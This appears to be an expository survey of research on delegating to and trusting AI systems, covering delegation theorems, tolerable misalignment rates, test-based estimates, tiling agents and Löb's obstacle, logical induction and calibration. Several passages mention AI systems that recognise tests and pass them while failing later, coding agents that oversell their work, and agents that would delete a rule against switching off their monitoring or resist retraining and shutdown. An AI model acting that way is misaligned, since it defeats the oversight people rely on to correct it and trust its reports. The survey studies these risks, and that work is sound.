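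The principal still disagrees with the AI about some tickets. If a ticket costs 0.9 and the AI's credence in rain is 0.6, the AI declines it, but a principal who knew the AI's credence would be certain of rain and buy it. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.4, because a menu of ordinary tickets isn't rich. A rich menu would also include a ticket at 0.9 that is void unless the AI's credence is 0.6. The principal values that ticket at 0.05, half of the 0.1 profit, but the AI would refuse it.

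Few everyday decisions have payoffs that, like this ticket's, depend on the AI's own credences. The theorem therefore gives little reason to refuse to delegate, say, stock control. But decisions about the AI itself, such as whether to retrain it or give it more authority, do have payoffs that depend on what it believes and values.

The same reasoning works when values differ. Suppose an AI always knows whether it will rain, but earns a commission it values at 0.2 on every ticket it buys. On dry days it will wrongly buy any ticket cheaper than 0.2. The principal, whose credence in rain is 0.5, would have bought those tickets anyway, so the AI's bias leaves the principal no worse off than deciding alone.

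### Whether the result sets a lower bound for opaque AI

Herrmann and colleagues concede that neither people nor neural networks consistently maximise expected utility, but argue that their results still set a lower bound on how hard alignment is. If universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment even when the AI is transparent and rational, they write, "the challenge only intensifies with opaque systems".

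This seems partly right. The theorem requires agreement under every profile the principal considers possible, and a principal who can't inspect an AI's values can rule out fewer profiles.

The lower bound is false as a mathematical claim, though, because dropping an idealisation can reduce the agreement required. Systems A and B, whose credences were (0.8, 0.2; 0.1, 0.9), are a counterexample. If A is the expert, it is only 80% sure of this, so it isn't clear in the theorem's sense. A principal who learned that A was the expert would be certain of world *a* and would accept a bet that wins 0.1 in *a* and loses 0.9 in *b*. A expects to lose 0.1 on that bet and declines it. The principal still totally trusts the expert and can delegate every decision to it. The trick in the proof doesn't work here, because if the bet is void in *b*, A expects to win 0.08 and accepts. The trick might also fail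 for an AI whose choices depend on context, because changing the menu could change its choice.

Delegating to an AI that is certain of its own beliefs and values therefore requires near-perfect agreement with it, but the theorem doesn't show what delegating to other AI systems requires. In practice, opacity probably makes delegation harder to justify because there is too little evidence about the AI, a problem the theorem doesn't address.

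### Scoring a limited delegation

A principal who wants help with one kind of work can ask how well the AI would do on average. Herrmann and colleagues adapt Konek's measure, the one Molinari used, which adds up the amounts at stake in losing gambles accepted and winning gambles rejected. Rejecting a gamble pays nothing. Let μ be a probability distribution over the gambles that might come up, and *D* the set of gambles that a decision-maker accepts. The expected loss, written *L*, is Konek's total averaged over μ and the principal's credences. If the principal and the AI would face the same gambles, the principal should delegate when

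$$L^{\mu}(D_{AI}) \le L^{\mu}(D_{\pi}).$$

This amounts to comparing expected payoffs, since the loss is how far a decision-maker falls short of perfect choices on average.

In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and a principal deciding alone would always open it, for an average of 2. The AI learns one value that isn't in the box before it decides. If it shared the principal's values, delegating to it would raise the average to 2.33. But the AI gets either 4 more or 3 less than the principal from opening a box, with equal probability, so it sometimes opens a box that the principal would want left shut and sometimes leaves one shut that the principal would want opened. The principal's average from delegating is therefore 1.92, slightly less than the 2 from deciding alone.

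Once reach differs, the two parties need separate distributions, μ_self for the gambles the principal would face and μ_delegate for those the AI would face. The loss is no longer enough, because perfect choices may be worth more under one distribution than the other. The paper therefore subtracts the gains from good gambles accepted, *G*, and has the principal delegate when

$$S^{\mu_{delegate}}(D_{AI}) \le S^{\mu_{self}}(D_{\pi}), \quad \text{where } S = L - G.$$

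Another example isolates the effect of reach by giving the principal and the AI the same beliefs, values and decision rule. The principal can access three boxes, worth 2, 0 and 0 on average to someone who opens only boxes with a non-negative expected value. The AI can access those three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. If each available box is equally likely to come up, the principal expects 0.67 alone and 1.9 from delegating, so the AI could charge a fee of up to 1.23 and still be worth using. Even an AI that tried to minimise the principal's payoff would be worth using if its worst option were better for the principal than the best one the principal could access alone.

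But the score *S* can give the wrong answer. It equals the expected payoff with the sign reversed, plus the value of the good gambles missed, so it penalises excessive caution too heavily. In a third example, a box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, and the principal would never open it. A risk-averse AI learns one value that isn't in the box and charges 50 dollars, which the paper's calculation deducts only when the AI opens the box. Based on the score, the paper recommends delegating. But the AI's choices are worth an average of 22.92 dollars and its fee averages 25, so the principal loses about 2 dollars by delegating and nothing by leaving the box shut. Comparing expected payoffs under the two distributions directly is safer, and the paper describes this as the aim before introducing the score.

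An AI with greater reach could create a situation where every option leaves you worse off, such as a lawsuit. The simple-gamble model also leaves out this danger, because rejecting a gamble always yields zero.

### How much misalignment is too much

Take a principal who picks the right one of two answers 70% of the time. An AI knows which answer is right 95% of the time and has them the wrong way round in the other 5%. In a share *m* of cases, whatever it knows, the AI prefers the wrong answer and tries to give it. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The AI gives the right answer in 95% of the cases where it wants to and, by accident, in 5% of those where it doesn't, so delegating is worth

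$$0.95(1-m) + 0.05m = 0.95 - 0.9m.$$

This is more than 0.7 if *m* is below about 0.28, so the principal can do better by delegating to an AI that tries to give the wrong answer in a quarter of cases.

Now suppose a wrong answer in those misaligned cases costs 10. Delegating is then worth

$$0.95(1-m) + m(0.05 - 0.95 \times 10) = 0.95 - 10.4m,$$

and *m* must be below about 0.024. If the cost is 1,000, the limit is roughly one case in 3,800.

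These figures assume that a principal who decided alone could not suffer the large loss, as when the danger comes from the AI's ability to affect more than the principal can. If the principal would also lose 10 for a wrong answer in the same cases, deciding alone would be worth only 0.7 − 3*m*, and the limit would rise to about 0.034.

Making the AI more accurate hardly helps, because an AI that knows more is also better at finding the wrong answer when its values conflict with yours. If the AI had perfect knowledge, the limits would be 0.30 and 0.027.

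### Estimating *m*

When all wrong answers are equally bad, the principal doesn't need to know *m* or whether the AI's errors come from ignorance or preference. The principal can count how often the AI is right. Herrmann and colleagues suggest something similar for repeated decisions, where the principal tries both delegating and deciding alone, and learns which works better. In their simulations, a standard learning algorithm settled on the better choice when payoffs didn't vary too much. They acknowledge that trial and error is less useful when the stakes are high.

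If rare, deliberate failures do the most damage, someone does have to estimate *m*. The developer has the most access to the system but also a commercial interest in a low number. Outside evaluators are more independent but usually see less. Because *m* is a share of the decisions the AI will face, an estimate made for writing code may be badly wrong for hiring staff. Neither the developer nor the evaluators can be sure which decisions those will be, so the organisation that deploys the AI has to supply that information.

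Tests can put an upper limit on *m* if the test cases are an independent random sample of the cases the AI will face and the testers can recognise every deliberate failure. Finding no deliberate failures in 124 cases would then give 95% confidence that *m* is below 0.024. If each failure cost 1,000, the principal would need about 11,400 cases without one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses a related problem by giving a high-probability upper bound on how much of the system's behaviour testers haven't yet seen, and updating it after each new output. The approach is based on methods for estimating how common unobserved animal species are.

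The weak point is the assumption that testing resembles use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can establish bounds on compliance only within the conditions tested. An AI that recognised the tests could pass all 124 and still fail later. Tests can miss a lot even when the AI doesn't recognise them. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that existing evaluations had not caught, and the model's persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions. Giving an AI more opportunities to act can therefore make an old estimate of *m* out of date.

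Evidence from real use avoids some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a study in which a separate AI model judged transcripts of 8,600 sessions with AI coding agents. In the public part of the data, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, where the agent made its work sound more complete or better tested than it was.

That figure isn't an estimate of *m*, even though it is close to the limit of 0.024. It counts sessions, each of which can contain many decisions. The judge could also mark an invented test result as severe without evidence that the agent knew it was false, while a failure that left no trace in the transcript would not be counted. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, searches users' responses to a model for signs of misaligned behaviour, which should work best for failures that users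 notice.

### Economic models of delegation

Economists have long studied when bosses should delegate to better-informed subordinates. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) assumes that the boss knows how closely their interests align. On average, the subordinate's favourite project earns the boss a known fraction of the profit from the boss's own favourite. Delegating hurts the boss when both are informed, because the boss would otherwise have overruled the subordinate, but it also leads the subordinate to put more effort into finding good projects. This benefit may not carry over to AI, since it isn't obvious that an AI system works harder when nobody can overrule it.

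Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares delegating to an agent with asking the agent for advice. The principal should delegate if the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty about the situation. An agent whose advice might be ignored has a reason to distort it, and the lost information can hurt the principal more than the agent's biased decisions would. Herrmann and colleagues object that such models assume a known bias. Dessein's main result does, but Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that Dessein also considers a bias that depends on the agent's private information, in which case either advice or delegation can be better.

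Their own model has a known probability of conflict, much like *m*. A manager and a worker face three projects. In most situations they want the same one, and in the rest they want opposite ones. The manager should delegate fully if the probability of conflict is below 0.3. Between 0.3 and about 0.48, it is better to forbid the project that hurts the manager most in a conflict and let the worker choose between the other two. In a laboratory experiment, managers who delegated imposed tighter restrictions when conflict was more likely, but the choice between delegating and asking for advice showed no clear trend.

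In other models, the principal doesn't know what a misaligned AI would do. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) assumes that an AI adviser is truthful with a known probability and otherwise sends whatever message would do the most harm. The safest policy is to take moderate advice at face value and treat extreme advice as if it were less extreme. If the question has only two possible answers, the principal should ignore an adviser that is less than 50% likely to be aligned. The required probability can be higher. If the principal in the 70% example knows only that one answer is right 70% of the time, keeping the final say doesn't help, and the AI must still be aligned in at least 72% of cases. With many possible answers, advice can be worth having even from an adviser that is much less likely to be aligned.

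*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) also doesn't assume a known probability that the AI is aligned. A designer weighs the best case against the worst when deciding whether an AI should choose which patients to treat, and can limit the number of patients treated in each group and the information the AI receives. The more the designer cares about the worst case, the more they restrict the AI to groups in which treatment helps about half the patients, where the designer's own knowledge is least useful. Limiting the AI's information can be worthwhile even though it makes a well-aligned AI less accurate, because a misaligned AI could use the same information to choose patients whom treatment would harm.

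## From an agent trusting itself to a person trusting an AI

Demski's programme is about when people can justifiably rely on AI systems, but its first theorems are about an agent deciding whether to leave itself unchanged. Demski and colleagues started there because it is the easiest case. An agent and its later self can have the same prior beliefs and values, so they avoid the conflict of interest that made delegation risky in Herrmann and colleagues' model. A theory that can't explain why such an agent would trust itself is unlikely to explain why a person should trust an AI system.

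Self-trust also matters for safety. Suppose a developer gives an AI a rule against switching off its own monitoring. If the AI would delete that rule given the chance, people must make sure it never gets the chance, which is why Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) that "we are effectively in a fight with it".

In this work, one agent (the trustor) trusts another (the trustee) if it would not prefer to modify the trustee, given the opportunity. A property of an agent *tiles*, like a pattern repeating across a floor, if the agent at earlier moments would not prefer to modify its later self in ways that could remove the property. The definition of trust also covers an AI's trust in people. An AI that trusted its operators in this sense would not want to interfere if they tried to retrain it or shut it down.

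This kind of trust always depends on the list of possible modifications. If an owner's only option is a button that would make a mediocre AI worse, the owner "trusts" the AI in this sense, because pressing the button would not help. Tiling also doesn't show that an agent has good values. An agent that aims to sell as many umbrellas as possible could tile just as well as one that aims to keep people dry.

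### Löb's obstacle

Researchers first studied tiling in agents that act on proofs. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that takes an action only after proving, in some formal theory *T*, that the action is safe. Suppose this agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. The agent can show that the successor will open a certain valve only if *T* proves that opening the valve is safe. To approve the successor, the agent must also show that if *T* proves that opening the valve is safe, then opening it really is safe.

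Löb's theorem makes that difficult, even though the agent relies on *T* for everything else. For any statement φ, if *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", then *T* also proves φ. So the agent can show that a proof of the valve's safety would be reliable only if it can already prove that the valve is safe.

The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* covers in the same chapter. Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong theory can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", and we add to *T* the axiom that φ is false. The enlarged theory can prove that *T* doesn't prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true. But if *T* doesn't prove φ, then adding the denial of φ to *T* creates no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and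 by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. The denial of φ therefore contradicts *T*, so *T* proves φ.

The agent doesn't know which actions its successor will consider, so it needs the guarantee for all of them. *T* would then have to prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, which LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes as the inability to establish trust by proving that a successor's conclusions will be true.

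An agent can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker theory, which the agent can prove reliable using its own stronger one. But the successor must then give its own successor an even weaker theory, so each generation loses reasoning power. Limited computing power doesn't seem to help either, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and time.

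Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also hold any solution to the *Vingean principle*, which says that a trustor must be able to trust a trustee without predicting exactly what it will do. An agent that could predict its successor's every move would have no need for a smarter successor, and a person who could predict an AI this well would have little need for it. Trust must therefore come from more general facts, such as how the trustee makes decisions. The Löbian obstacle is serious because it forces the agent to go back to checking actions one at a time.

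Critics have doubted that the obstacle matters much in practice, because people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without solving it and programmers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs. These examples do not give an agent a general guarantee about a successor that reasons as it does, but they suggest that real systems may not need one.

### How probabilities help

The obstacle looks much weaker for an agent that needs only high probability. Stuart Armstrong made this point in *Probabilistic Löb theorem* (2013), which shows that the standard proof of Löb's theorem fails when translated into probabilities. When a reader asked whether another proof might work, the reply was that none could, because Paul Christiano and colleagues had shown that a coherent set of probabilities can violate the translated theorem.

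Their construction relies on the reasoner being slightly uncertain about its own probabilities. Consider the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below 90%." A reasoner that knows its own probabilities exactly can't consistently assign one to this sentence. If it assigns 90% or more, the sentence is false and should get 0%. If it assigns less, the sentence is true and should get 100%. Christiano and colleagues' reasoner knows its probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small error, so it can assign the sentence 90% and be 90% sure that its exact figure is slightly below 90%, without contradiction.

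This construction didn't yet produce an agent that could trust itself. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced it, warned that researchers still needed a version that a computer could run and an account of how a self-modifying agent would use it. A later tool, the *reflective oracle*, lets probabilistic agents reason about themselves and one another by letting every computation look ahead to the output of any other, including its own. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski objects that this is infeasible in our universe and fails the Vingean principle, since it is easy to trust someone whose every action you can foresee.

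Demski has since lost interest in the logical approach. In a reply to a reader of the same post, Demski argues that results about probabilities can be strong enough, and that it is better to aim to prove that a system's safety properties last under reasonable assumptions than to prove every action safe. Löb's theorem may still matter for cooperation between agents that can read each other's code, which is the subject of Critch's paper.

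### Agents that keep their commitments

An agent that maximises expected utility may still want to change itself. In a thought experiment known as *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the flip, a plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10. An agent that decides by its latest information will refuse, so before the flip it would like to change itself so that it pays.

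*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this temptation. The agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything, and so pays the $10. In Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, the agent considers one situation at a time. Write *c*(*o*) for what the agent does after observing *o*, *p* for its prior credences and *u* for its utility. Then

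$$c(o) = \arg\max_a E_p(u \mid c(o) = a).$$

The right side is the action *a* with the highest expected utility, supposing the agent takes *a* whenever it observes *o*. The expectation uses the prior even if the agent has since learned a lot.

Choosing one action at a time can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button, forgets its choice, is told that this is the second round, and presses again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks it will press red in the other round with probability *q*, red is worth 5*q* and green 10(1 − *q*). It therefore presses red whenever *q* is above two-thirds, and can end up with $5 instead of $10. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, avoids this by choosing a complete *policy* in a single step. A policy lists what to do after every possible observation, and UDT 1.1 chooses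 the one that presses green both times.

### Three theorems about self-trust

*Understanding Trust* contains a result for each version of UDT, plus a more demanding one for UDT 1.0. Each proof compares a self-modifying action with a harmless action that looks the same from outside. For example, if a robot can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, the harmless action is pretending to rewire them.

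Theorem 1 is about UDT 1.1 and assumes *Policy Fairness*, the condition that a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. Any policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. The two are equally good under Policy Fairness, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Some assumption like this is necessary, because agents would have a reason to rewire themselves in an environment that rewarded it. But Policy Fairness also rules out some ordinary reasons for changing an AI, such as halving the electricity bill without affecting any decision, or making the code readable to auditors because a customer would pay more for it.

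Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't meet the Vingean principle in any interesting way. UDT 1.1 settles everything in one enormous calculation, so there is no later decision-maker to trust. Nobody could build a powerful agent that way, because real agents have to think again when they reach a new situation.

Theorem 2 is about UDT 1.0 and adds *Policy Coordination*, which says that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own overall, each of its actions must also look at least as good as the agent's own when considered separately. This excludes the button problem, where two green presses are the better policy but each may look worse on its own. If the agent preferred a self-modifying action to every harmless one, we could remove the self-modification from its policy and keep the behaviour the same. The new policy would be just as good by Policy Fairness, so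 by Policy Coordination its harmless action would have to look at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the agent's preference.

The three researchers sharply criticise their own proof. They had hoped to explain where an agent's trust in itself could come from, but the agent in their proof trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

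Theorem 3 comes closer. Suppose a delivery robot loads its van in the morning and chooses a route in the afternoon, with these payoffs.

| | Motorway | Back road |
|---|---|---|
| Light load | 10 | 8 |
| Heavy load | 7 | 9 |

In the morning, the robot can also load lightly and hard-wire itself to take the motorway. The proof shows that, under five assumptions, this is no better than loading the van and leaving the route to its later self.

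*Limited Self-Modification* means that each modification fixes exactly one other choice and can't force further modifications. *Fine-Grained Fairness* means that hard-wiring the motorway is worth exactly as much as loading lightly if the robot would take the motorway anyway. That value can't exceed 10, the value of the best combination of load and route.

The strongest assumption is *Faith in Joint Argmax*, where "argmax" means the option with the highest value. The robot must expect at least 10 from loading lightly and then taking whichever route belongs to the best combination, even if it hasn't yet worked out which route that is. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that its calculation will select the back road, and the back road is still worth only 8, it expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, so it would gain 0.4 by hard-wiring the motorway.

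*Action Coordination* means that the robot is certain that the route in the best combination also looks best by itself. Under UDT 1.0, the robot judges the route using its prior credences about the load. If it is 60% confident that it will load heavily, the motorway is worth 8.2 and the back road 8.6, so it will choose the back road. The most it can then get without modifying itself is 9, from a heavy load, and hard-wiring would again do better.

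The last assumption, *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*, means that the robot is certain it will choose whatever has the highest expected utility, though not what that will be. If all five assumptions hold, "supposing I take the route that looks best" tells the robot nothing new, and the proof can drop the phrase. Writing *m* for the hard-wiring action, *o* for the morning and *o*′ for the afternoon, the argument is

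$$\begin{aligned}
E_p(u \mid c(o)=m) &\le \max_{a,\,a'} E_p(u \mid c(o)=a,\ c(o')=a') \\
&\le \max_{a} E_p(u \mid c(o)=a,\ c(o')=\text{best pair's route}) \\
&= \max_{a} E_p(u \mid c(o)=a,\ c(o')=\text{route that looks best}) \\
&= \max_{a} E_p(u \mid c(o)=a),
\end{aligned}$$

where *a* ranges over the harmless morning actions.

This result is Vingean because the robot relies on how it will decide, not on a forecast of the decision. But Demski and colleagues point out that Faith in Joint Argmax almost breaks the principle. It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The assumption also holds if the robot overestimates the value of its later choice. A robot that expects 11 from its afternoon self and gets 8 has no incentive to modify itself, so the theorem can apply to an overconfident agent.

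They also consider the limits on self-modification severe, though they expect any realistic theorem to have some. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because at any finite time most of the consequences are still to come. The proof also requires an agent that can reason about its own expectations without contradiction. Christiano and colleagues' construction might make this possible, but no computer could run it.

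An unsigned working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax the strongest assumption. If the robot's faith falls short by some amount, its preference for self-modification can't exceed that amount, as with the 0.4 above. The note then argues that the average shortfall goes to zero as the agent learns. That would be progress, but the average can approach zero despite rare failures. An agent that preferred to modify itself only in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on would do so only seven times in a million rounds, yet one irreversible modification could remove a safeguard. One version of the argument also requires the agent to try every combination of actions repeatedly, so it doesn't help when some combinations are catastrophic.

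Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), treats self-modification differently. In the earlier theorems, self-modifying actions are a separate class with known effects, and they always work. In the new paper, any action may disrupt the agent's computation, with a probability that depends on the agent's beliefs. Demski considers this an incremental improvement. It is more realistic because a robot can damage itself by driving through a flood as well as by picking up a soldering iron.

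### When the trustor is a person

The proof of Theorem 3 uses one set of credences and one utility function throughout. Suppose the company's owner, rather than the robot, is deciding whether to hard-wire the motorway. The owner's payoffs are the ones in the table, but the robot dislikes tolls and prefers the back road. The owner may know exactly how the robot decides, but that knowledge now leads to the opposite conclusion. With a light load, the robot will choose the back road, which is worth 8 to the owner, while hard-wiring the motorway is worth 10.

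Shared values aren't enough either. If the robot is 90% sure that the motorway is blocked and the owner thinks the chance is 10%, the owner has to decide whether the robot knows something or has made a mistake. This question doesn't arise in the theorem because it has only one prior. A human owner also rarely knows how an AI system decides, and satisfying a premise like Knowledge of Decision Procedure for a large neural network would require a major scientific discovery.

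Demski accepts that the gap is large. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, researchers could solve self-trust for agents with limited computing power and still learn little about human trust in AI, because the results mainly suit AI systems whose values are completely specified. Some existing models let an AI learn a person's values but assume the person already knows those values. Demski wants a theory that also covers people who are unsure what they value, groups whose members disagree, and cases where a person and an AI describe the world in different terms.

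The two problems are still usefully linked. Suppose the only modification available is to fix the AI's choice in one situation, as in Theorem 3. An owner who doesn't want to do so must expect the AI's own choice to be at least as good as any fixed option. If this holds for every decision problem, it is the condition Dorst and colleagues call Value, which is equivalent to total trust. Faith in Joint Argmax is very close to assuming that the agent already values its later self in this sense. A better theory would explain where that trust comes from, and then address whether a second agent could earn it.

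### Logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to statements whose truth depends only on calculation. It shows how a reasoner with limited computing power can come to trust its later beliefs. For example, nobody will probably ever compute the 10^100th digit of π, but it is reasonable to assign a 10% probability to its being a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that uncertainty, because it assumes an ideal reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

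The method works like a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The traders are computer programs, and a share's price on a given day is the reasoner's credence in the statement. In Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, a theorem prover gradually settles statements and feeds its results to the market, which gives probabilities to whatever the prover hasn't yet proved. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trading program can exploit, meaning that none can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

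This relaxes the usual demand that a rational person never accept bets that guarantee a loss. Demski and colleagues note that a bookmaker who has done more calculation than you can always find such bets. The market only has to prevent exploitation by strategies that are reasonably easy to find and carry out.

Self-trust follows from this requirement. Let *P*ₙ(φ) be the price of φ on day *n*, and let *m* be a later day. Roughly, for any threshold *t*,

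$$E_n(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > t) \gtrsim t,$$

where φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and any shortfall disappears as *n* grows. So if the reasoner supposes that it will later be more than 70% confident of φ, it should be at least about 70% confident under that supposition. This is the total trust inequality, with the reasoner's later self as the expert. A related theorem extends it to quantities.

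Suppose the inequality fails at *t* = 0.7. A share in "the later price of φ will be above 0.7" costs 0.50 today, and a share in "φ is true and its later price will be above 0.7" costs 0.30. The ratio is 0.6, which is below 0.7. A trader buys one share of the second kind for 0.30 and sells 0.7 of a share of the first kind for 0.35, gaining 0.05. If the later price turns out to be 0.7 or lower, both shares are worthless and the trader keeps the 0.05. If it is higher, the trader owes 0.70 but holds what amounts to a share in φ, which sells for more than 0.70, so the trader still profits. If the market kept making this mistake, the profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor has to stop making it.

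The exact theorem needs a soft threshold, as the statement "the later price of this statement will be below 0.5" shows. If the later price is 0.5 or more, the statement is false, so a reasoner that supposes the price will be that high should have no confidence in the statement. With a soft threshold, a price barely above 0.5 hardly counts, and the inequality still holds because the market keeps the price extremely close to 0.5.

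This kind of self-trust is guaranteed only in the long run, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee also covers only beliefs, not actions. Sam Eisenstat has a limited tiling result for agents that make decisions using logical induction, but combining logical induction with updateless decision theory (UDT) has proved hard, partly because UDT relies on the agent's prior.

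Demski and colleagues illustrate what they want instead with another version of the mugging problem. The coin now has an unknown bias, and the predictor shows you some practice flips. If the predictor asks what you would do after seeing *those* flips, you should pay only if you estimate the chance of heads at less than 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the flips you might have seen, you should ignore the evidence and pay. A good updateless agent would treat the results of its own thinking the same way, using them whenever that helps. No one has yet proved a theorem to that effect. Even describing what such an agent "observes" as it thinks is awkward, because a statement listing all its current credences is longer than any statement to which it has assigned a credence.

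### One inductor for people and another for AI

Demski has since given these questions a lower priority. *Abram Demski*, a page about this work from the research training programme MATS, describes a simpler model in which agents do update on what they learn. The model has two learning processes, one for human progress and one for AI progress, and both are logical inductors. Demski hopes this is a little closer to what happens in leading AI companies.

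In 2026, Demski and Anson Berns began translating Dorst and colleagues' theorems into this setting. According to *what comes with cheap math*, the translation gives an abstract test of whether an AI is trustworthy, which they then apply to proposals for building one. Berns concentrates on negative results and Demski on positive ones. Demski also hopes to learn when repeated self-improvement by AI goes well or badly.

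The simplest version of the test would replace the reasoner's later price with the AI's. If *H* is the human inductor and *A* the AI, the condition is

$$E^{H}_n(\varphi \mid A_n(\varphi) > t) \gtrsim t.$$

The trading argument doesn't guarantee this, because it depends on resale. When a reasoner's later price for φ is above 0.7, the trader can resell φ at that price in the same market. A high price in the AI's market doesn't help a trader who can sell only in the human's market, where the price of φ may still be 0.2.

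A human can learn from experience whether to trust an AI when questions get answered. Suppose the human inductor sees the AI's prices for a set of statements, and proofs soon settle them. If 80% of the statements the AI prices above 0.7 turn out to be true, traders who follow the AI will make money, and the human inductor will learn to trust the AI at that threshold; if only 40% are true, it will learn not to.

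Moral and philosophical questions may never get such answers, and they are among those Demski cares about most. Another motivation for the project is to work out how people should give an AI feedback on moral questions when they are unsure of the answers. On those questions, the human inductor needs some other reason to trust the AI, such as an argument that the AI reasons as people would if they had longer to think. A good record on mathematics would be fairly weak evidence that it does.

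### What Lean did and didn't catch

Demski and Berns worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, asking it to verify everything in the proof-checking language Lean, and sometimes asked GPT 5.5 for a second opinion. Demski had not read the Lean proofs, or even the statements of the theorems in Lean. Instead, they asked the AI how the proofs had gone and whether the proofs really formalised the claims, then studied ordinary written versions of the arguments. These conversations exposed the gaps between the claims and the statements verified in Lean, and Demski expects that more remain.

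For example, a summary might state that the human inductor eventually trusts the AI on every question, while the Lean theorem includes an extra premise that the AI's prices approach the human ones. Lean would correctly accept the proof, even though the premise assumes most of the conclusion. Asking an AI to check for such mismatches is useful, but it relies on the judgement of the kind of system the theorems are about.

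Demski describes three places where the work can go wrong. The Lean code may not match the written explanation, the explanation may not match the idea Demski had in mind, and the idea may not match reality. Lean can't check any of these. Demski was not sure that the work went faster than it would have without AI. Working with AI shifted Demski's attention from the mathematics to intuitions, which made the two ways of working hard to compare.

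With the post, Demski released AI conversations, summaries, recordings of meetings and an incomplete draft, and warned that some of the material was probably "AI slop". A human-written version was expected to take at least a couple more weeks. No finished version seems to have appeared since, so the two-inductor results are still best treated as provisional.

Demski lists several ways in which the model is unrealistic even if all the results are correct. One is that its decision theory is naive. In *Newcomb's problem*, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to take just that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. An agent in the model takes both boxes and usually ends up with $1,000. Before the prediction, such an agent would want to rewire itself to take only the closed box, so the model fails the test of self-trust that the programme began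 with.

The model also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose an AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and depositors withdraw their money only if the forecast is high. Either a 95% forecast or a 5% forecast might then be accurate, and a principal could trust either one and be right about the outcome. The AI's choice between them would decide whether the bank survived, but the trust inequality does not favour the less harmful forecast.

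Finally, the scheme covers only *outer alignment*, the problem of specifying an objective that would lead to good results if an AI pursued it. Training might still produce a system that pursues something else. In the discussion below *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski warned that an unfamiliar learning algorithm may contain inner agents with their own aims, and that showing what the algorithm eventually converges to is not very reassuring, because interesting systems take too long to converge.

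## Why calibrated confidence may not tell a person when to rely on AI

In Demski and Berns's model, a human can learn from settled questions how often the AI's confident answers are right. But someone who uses an AI system to decide a case usually has their own opinion about it, and has to combine that opinion with the AI's answer. Machine-learning researchers have mostly recommended calibrated probabilities for this purpose, because they think people will know how far to rely on an answer given 70% confidence if such answers are right 70% of the time. In practice, people often struggle to tell from these probabilities when to rely on the AI, and Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated ones.

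In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) explain this mathematically, proving that in some situations a person can make the best decisions with calibrated AI confidence only by using it in a way that looks perverse. They also propose another condition for the AI, *human-alignment*, which concerns how its confidence relates to the person's own and is unrelated to value alignment.

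### A calibrated AI that misleads a loan officer

Suppose a loan officer has to decide whether to lend to each applicant. After an interview, the officer has either low or high confidence that the applicant will repay. An AI system that reads only the written application then gives its own probability, and the officer decides. The officer prefers lending to people who will repay and refusing people who won't, so there is a break-even probability of repayment, *c*, above which lending is better. If *g* is the gain from lending, rather than refusing, to someone who will repay, and *k* is the cost of lending, rather than refusing, to someone who won't, it is

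$$c = \frac{k}{g+k}.$$

For the umbrella, *g* is 3 and *k* is 1, so the threshold is 25%. If every right decision is worth 1 and every wrong one 0, the threshold is 50%.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that the person's decision rule is *monotone*, meaning that if the person says yes given their own confidence and the AI's, they would also have said yes if either or both had been higher and nothing else had changed. If a doctor treats a patient when both the doctor and the AI are 70% confident that treatment will help, the doctor would surely have treated the same patient if both had been 80% confident.

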